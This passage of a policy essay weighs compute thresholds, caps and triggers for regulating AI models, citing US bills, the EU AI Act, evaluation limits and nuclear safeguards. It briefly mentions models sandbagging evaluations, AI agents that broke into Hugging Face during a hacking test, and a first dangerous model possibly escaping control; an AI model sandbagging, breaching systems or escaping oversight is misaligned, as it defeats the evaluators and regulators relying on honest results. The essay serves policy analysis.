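This disagreement underlies the current dispute in Washington over where to set the threshold. Anthropic had drafted a bill with its recommended threshold of 10^25 operations, and by October 2026 the bill was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in a post that as written the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if it applied only to true frontier companies. At the end of November he added that leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb than large ones (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

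Sacks is right that a lower threshold covers many more models. In Kumar and Manning's figures, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would have raised the number of models covered in April 2025 from 2 to about 30, and it roughly doubles their median estimate for 2028. His hundredfold comparison is weaker because it measures the frontier by the largest training runs. If Anthropic advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, some leading models are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold and fall below the current American one.

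A rough calculation shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose that, with typical methods, a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations, and that efficiency varies between models as much as Mertens and colleagues found, with the 90th percentile 41 times the 10th. If the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is log₁₀ 41 / 2.56 ≈ 0.63. The chance that a model trained with C operations is dangerous is then

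p = Φ(log₁₀(C / 10^26) / 0.63)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance that the model is dangerous | Harmless models for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 6% | 17 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 20% | 4 |
| 10^26 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 78% | 0.3 |
| 10^27 | 94% | 0.06 |

With a limit of 10^26 operations, a regulator misses the one in five models at 3 × 10^25 that are dangerous and regulates the roughly one in five at 3 × 10^26 that are harmless. Lowering the limit to 10^25 brings the dangerous models at 3 × 10^25 under the rules, along with four harmless models for each dangerous one. Close to the new limit, the rules cover seventeen harmless models for each dangerous one.

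The exact ratios mean little, because the danger level of 10^26 is invented and a 41-fold spread on one benchmark probably overstates how much models differ overall. The calculation also leaves out training data, safeguards and access, which make compute a worse guide to danger. But as long as efficiency varies at all, some harmless models will use more compute than some dangerous ones. Moving the limit can then only reduce the number of dangerous models missed by catching more harmless ones, or the reverse.

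Legislators can reduce the burden on small companies by adding a revenue test. SB 53 requires safety frameworks only from companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This test answers much of Sacks's concern about cost, but it lets a small company with a dangerous model escape the main duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages risks for years.

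### Errors under a cap and under a trigger

The best place for the line depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Suppose a miss costs M and a false catch costs F. A regulator should catch a model if the expected cost of missing it, p × M, is greater than the expected cost of catching it wrongly, (1 − p) × F. That means catching every model for which

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is four times as bad as catching a harmless one, the regulator should catch models with more than a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the limit in the example above should be about 3 × 10^25. If a miss is twenty times as bad, the limit falls to about 9 × 10^24, close to Anthropic's number. If it is a thousand times as bad, the limit falls to about 10^24, which happens to be MIRI's number. People who agree on how compute relates to danger can therefore want very different limits because they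 disagree about how bad a miss would be.

Under a trigger, F is the cost of complying with the rules, which can be substantial. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the technology executive Darren Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might not be able to absorb such costs. But most of the duties in the American state laws are lighter, and a developer who fulfils them may release the model. Meta's experiments with Llama 3.1 are a good example of the testing a trigger is meant to bring about, because nobody could have been confident that the model was harmless until someone had tested it.

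Under a hard cap, F is the value of everything the model would have done. For the invented weather model, that could include better warnings of storms and floods. A cap also makes false catches hard to discover. A regulator with a trigger can compare the test results of models above the line with their compute, and raise the line if nearly all of them prove harmless. Under a cap, those models don't exist, so the regulator can't test them. Exempting a whole field helps only if the regulator can tell in advance that the field's models are harmless.

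Missing a dangerous model is also worse under a cap than under a trigger. Governments that use a trigger expect dangerous models to exist, so they have reason to pay for security, monitoring and emergency plans as well. A missed model escapes some tests, but people are already dealing with others like it. Governments adopt a cap because they don't expect to manage such models safely. One efficient training run below the cap could then produce the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent, and if somebody published its parameters, no government could recall them.

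A cap also gives developers a stronger reason than a trigger does to make models below the limit more capable. A company that stays under a trigger avoids some paperwork and testing, but may decide that this isn't worth having a weaker model. Under a cap, more efficient training is the only legal way to build a more capable model. Models just below a cap could therefore be more dangerous than models trained with the same compute under a trigger, unless the agreement also restricts research on algorithms, as MIRI proposes.

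## Why rules still use compute, and what could be measured instead

A regulator can know a model's training compute before training starts, whereas more direct measures of danger, such as tests of what the model can do, are available only afterwards. This is the main reason laws still use compute despite its errors as a proxy, and it is also central to the argument for a hard cap.

### The case for counting operations

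In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the most detailed defence of compute as a regulatory measure. They defend it on practical grounds and don't claim that it is accurate. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

A developer can easily calculate the total compute used in training, a single number that doesn't go out of date as test scores do. The developer can also estimate it in advance, because a run on tens of thousands of chips has to be planned. A regulator can therefore require strong security from the first day of training. Outsiders can also check the total, at least in principle, since a cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long without seeing any code or data. Compute also tracks cost. By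 Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and those for 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold doesn't affect most universities and small companies.

They also consider compute limits hard to evade. A developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, but a developer can deliberately score low on a test without weakening the model much. They regard better algorithms as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but the distinction matters little to a regulator, because a dangerous model below the threshold escapes the rules whatever the developer's motive.

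Part of the case for using compute has weakened. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. But for Composer 2.5, Cursor's later training made up 85% of the total. Outside checks on compute are also possible but still rare. In December 2026, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, but hardly anyone outside the company could check the actual figure.

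Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should be a first filter. They argue that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more reversible its consequences should be. Crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. A few precautions, such as protecting the parameters from theft, can begin at the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if the model proves harmless. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment.

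Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a compute threshold, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that nobody expects to be dangerous. Many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford these tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies able to evaluate models well. It defends using them only for duties such as registration, and says that rules restricting deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis.

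### Hooker's critique and the California report

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, published a long critique of compute thresholds in 2024. Ansari quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her argument concerns better algorithms and post-training, but she also objects that governments had not explained why they chose their numbers. A product may combine several models that each fall below a threshold, and the rules don't specify whether to add up their compute. Developers can also manipulate separate thresholds for separate fields. Under President Biden's order, a developer could have avoided the lower biological threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data.

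Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to what thresholds are for. This answers part of the critique, since a threshold used as a filter doesn't have to measure risk accurately if better tests follow. Those tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that it misses. The threshold therefore has to be lower than its defenders might like, which means more models to test.

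The 2025 California report by Bommasani and colleagues takes a position between these two. It advises against using compute alone, and says that if legislators use compute at all, it may work best as a cheap initial screen. The report suggests comparing measures by when the result is known, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can check it. It illustrates the last point with an earlier New York rule on AI, which let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them and had very poor compliance.

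Even *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere's policy paper on Hooker's essay, does not recommend abolishing compute thresholds. It suggests additional measures, thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting compute. Cohere develops models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its proposals are close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how soon compute will stop being useful even as a filter.

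### Room for error in the European law

Under the EU's AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with tools such as benchmarks, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have these capabilities, but both the developer and the European Commission can challenge that presumption. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that month, but according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, it did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

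*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue in the notification that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. The Commission must reject any argument it finds insufficiently substantiated, and the model then stays in the systemic-risk class. Meta could make such an argument for a model like Llama 3.1 405B by citing its experiments with volunteers, though the word "exceptionally" in the article suggests that few arguments should succeed.

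The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria, listed in an annex, include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the model's capabilities and the number of users. A developer with new and detailed reasons can request a reassessment six months after the designation, and can try again six months after a refusal. The Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose such a risk.

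These provisions address both false catches and misses, but they work less well for misses. Developers have to notify the Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission has to find models below that threshold itself, and a small distilled model may go unnoticed until many people are using it.

Regulators also need staff to examine what they find. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to models, order corrective measures and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). But its evaluation unit had only 36 people just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2028 is 165 models, and if developers offered all of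 them in Europe, a unit of that size would have more than four models per person.

A hard cap could also let regulators designate models below the threshold, but it would give developers much less opportunity to argue that the threshold should not apply to their model. Meta's evidence about Llama 3.1 came from tests on the finished model. Under a cap, a developer would have to make its case before training, using only the planned data and design.

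### Testing what a model can do

Heim and Koessler made what they call a first pass at rating compute and its alternatives on several properties. The table shows five of the measures.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
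| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Risk estimates correlate best with risk because they assess it directly, but for such a new technology they depend heavily on expert judgement and can miss whole scenarios. Capability evaluation is the nearest counterpart to measuring yield, because the evaluator observes what the finished model can do. Evaluators give the model standard tests, ask specialists to look for dangerous abilities, or compare people who have the model with people who don't. They can run some of these evaluations on a partly trained model, but not before training starts.

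An evaluation shows that a model can do at least as much as it did in the test. Showing that it can't do something is much harder. Suppose evaluators make n independent attempts at a dangerous task and all of them fail. The highest success rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. After a hundred failures, the true rate could still be 3%, and an attacker who made a thousand attempts could expect about thirty successes. More attempts would lower this bound, but only for the prompts, tools and token budgets the evaluators used. An evaluator who had stopped at the smaller token budget in AISI's hacking tests would have reported only a seventh of the time horizon found with the larger one.

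Under the nuclear test ban, a test's yield could also be lower than the finished weapon's. A 150 kt explosion could help certify a 450 kt warhead, just as a model with much greater abilities can produce a modest test result. But nuclear designers knew how much material they had removed and could calculate the full yield, whereas AI developers have no similar way to calculate abilities that a test failed to bring out.

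Some underestimates are deliberate. A company can choose easy tests or train a model to do badly on particular ones, and a model may itself underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Countries can also disguise nuclear explosions by setting them off in a large underground cavity that muffles the seismic signal. Larger explosions need larger cavities, so hiding a very large test this way is impractical, whereas an AI developer who wants a lower score faces no comparable engineering problem.

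Experts also disagree about which tests to use. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, but European Parliament Research reported in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested European standards for general-purpose models. Developers rely on a code of practice in the meantime. A regulator who based the legal threshold on a test score today would have to choose the test, and developers would then have a strong reason to train their models with it in mind.

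Evaluation can itself be dangerous. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an internal test of hacking skill. Even an accurate score at the end of the test would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Better isolation from the internet could have prevented it without any limit on compute.

### Effective compute, money and the pace of research

A threshold based on effective compute wouldn't, in principle, erode as methods improved, but the regulator would have to know how much more efficient algorithms had become. A training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, measured against a reference date two years earlier, has an effective compute of about 1.3 × 10^26 if algorithms improve 2.1-fold a year, and about 1.1 × 10^27 if they improve sixfold a year. Researchers have published both rates, so the choice of study could decide whether the law applied.

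Instead of relying on average rates of efficiency improvement, a regulator could test each model to measure its particular gain. The result would be available only after training, and its accuracy would depend on the test. It may also reveal how far a company's secret methods have advanced. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute promising but recommend that regulators not use it yet. Companies have the data to use it internally, for example to decide when a model has improved enough to need new tests.

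Adding inference compute to the count raises another problem because the threshold would then depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out.

Developer size is easier to establish, because a regulator can look up revenue or headcount before a training run begins. The regulator can use either figure to spare small companies paperwork, but Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on such figures to find dangerous models. DeepSeek was a small company when it produced a highly influential model, and in 2025 even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were small by some conventional measures, such as headcount. A threshold based on company size could miss such developers and include a large manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI.

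A limit on spending for a particular model avoids the mistake about manufacturers. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, used a training cost threshold of $100 million. But a fixed sum buys more compute every year. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that operations per dollar double every 2.1 years, or grow about 1.4-fold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the effective compute a fixed budget buys grows about 4.2-fold a year. A spending limit would therefore loosen faster than a limit on operations. A limit on total research spending would include the many small experiments that a limit on single runs misses, although companies could shift costs between projects, subsidiaries and countries.

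Regulators could also measure how much AI speeds up AI research. This speedup is a property of a company rather than a model, and it affects how quickly every limit on operations becomes outdated. Ziosi lists fully automated AI research among the new problems California will have to address. METR's study of Anthropic shows how difficult the speedup is to measure. After 11 weeks of inside access, the estimates still ranged widely and the cause was still disputed. By the time such a result is ready, the company may have been using the relevant models for months.

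Regulators can't use a figure this uncertain to decide whether a particular training run is legal, but they could use it to decide when to review the other thresholds. If an assessment found that research had doubled in speed, officials who had planned to revise a limit every two years would need to revise it after about one.

### Counting fissile material

Nuclear rules also limit inputs, which resemble compute more than yield does. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before anyone can use it in a weapon.

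The weight of fissile material, like training compute, is known before the dangerous product exists and only loosely predicts the result. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kg of enriched uranium and released about 15 kt. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium and released about 21 kt, nearly fifteen times as much energy per kilogram. The bombs differed in design as well as material. The Nagasaki bomb compressed its core with explosives, so a much larger share of it split before it blew apart. Better design can therefore reduce the material a bomb needs, much as better algorithms reduce the operations needed for training.

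In 1995, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut its significant quantity for plutonium from 8 kg to 1 kg because skilled designers needed much less than the agency assumed. The IAEA kept 8 kg. Von Hippel and colleagues describe a 2 kg core, a quarter of that amount, as about the smallest practical size.

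Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases roughly 17 kilotons, so no fission design can yield more than that per kilogram. A bomb also needs enough material to sustain a chain reaction. Nobody knows a comparable minimum for the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability, so a regulator can't be sure that any particular limit is low enough.

A significant quantity is a goal for detection rather than a cap. Inspectors plan their work so that they would notice in time if a country diverted that much, and a country may legally own many tonnes under inspection. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did impose a hard cap on an input. Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, at a maximum enrichment of 3.67%. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, and therefore

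203 × 0.0367 ≈ 7.4 kg of uranium-235

or about a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. The negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. They also limited the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and restricted research on faster ones, because better machines would have shortened that year. MIRI's proposal combines a limit on an input with restrictions on research for much the same reason.

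The Iran nuclear agreement shows that governments can enforce a cap on an input, set well below the dangerous level. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, until it exceeded the cap in July 2019, a year after the United States withdrew. But uranium is different from a trained model. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its containers, and material used in one bomb can't be used in another. A developer can copy a trained model without repeating the training, so one violation of a compute cap could do more lasting damage than the loss of a single significant quantity of uranium.

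### A crude limit with a wide margin

Supporters of a hard cap on compute can accept nearly every criticism of compute as a measure and still want the cap. Nobody knows how much compute a catastrophic capability needs. Supporters argue that if the first model with such a capability might escape control or reach people who would misuse it, an early limit set far too low is safer than an accurate limit that applies only once the model exists. MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations follows this reasoning.

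MIRI's proposal conflicts directly with Heim and Koessler's advice that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds, since it would place a ban well below the main thresholds now in law. Heim and Koessler recognise that a threshold below the frontier gives a large "margin of safety", and say that one could be justified if society fails to adapt to stronger models. But they are discussing regulation and testing, not a ban. MIRI's position makes sense only if some misses could not be undone.

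A rough calculation shows what a margin can achieve. Suppose the best guess is that a catastrophic capability needs 10^27 operations today, but that this guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1 on a logarithmic scale. Individual models also vary in efficiency, with a standard deviation of 0.63 as before. The combined standard deviation is √(1² + 0.63²) ≈ 1.18. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the chance that a model trained exactly at a limit L is dangerous after t years is

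p = Φ((log₁₀ L + t × log₁₀ 3 − 27) / 1.18)

| Years after the limit takes effect | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 19% | 4% |
| 4 | 47% | 18% |
| 6 | 77% | 45% |

The starting guess of 10^27 is invented, and a different guess would shift every figure, so the pattern is more informative than the figures themselves. Lowering the limit tenfold greatly reduces the risk at first, but after two years the risk is nearly as high as it was at the start under the higher limit. A margin measured in operations therefore gives only temporary protection. Restrictions on research would slow the loss of that margin, so the case for a cap depends heavily on whether governments could enforce those restrictions.

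The argument also needs a reason not to set the limit even lower, because ignorance about the dangerous level would equally justify a limit of 10^22 or 10^20 operations, which would stop a great deal of ordinary research. Experience provides some guidance, since people have used many models trained with around 10^24 operations and none has caused a catastrophe. That is decent evidence about those models with the methods and tools of their day, but weaker evidence about models trained with the same compute and better algorithms.

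A cap gives up the benefits of larger models and also reduces what governments learn. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies while late ones leave society exposed, and presents California's law as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. A hard cap protects against acting too late but produces less of that evidence. Researchers could still improve their tests by studying smaller models and existing models above the cap.

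Lifting the cap could be dangerous too. Suppose the cap lasted three years while algorithms improved threefold a year and chips kept getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite. When it was lifted, the same money would buy about 27 × 2.7 ≈ 73 times as much effective compute as before, and developers could make a very large jump at once. If restrictions on research stopped algorithmic progress, cheaper chips would still give a 2.7-fold increase. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many algorithmic gains depend on scale suggests that the increase would fall between these two figures.

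The safety-margin argument therefore justifies a temporary cap much better than a permanent one. It is strongest if governments believe that missing one dangerous model could cause irreversible harm, can restrict research as well as training, and use the time to develop better tests. If none of these conditions holds, a cap still has most of its drawbacks but gives only a few years of protection.

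Governments could also raise a cap in steps and test the models at each one. Transformer suggests a similar approach for triggers, in which regulators would raise the threshold when models at one level prove harmless. If each step allowed three times as much compute, going from 10^24 to 10^26 operations would take just over four steps. If the average result for the Llama models held, each step would about double the length of the tasks models could handle, so evaluators would face a moderate increase each time instead of a hundredfold jump in compute. Evaluators could still miss an ability that appeared suddenly or that users drew out later, and everyone would have to wait for the tests before training anything larger.
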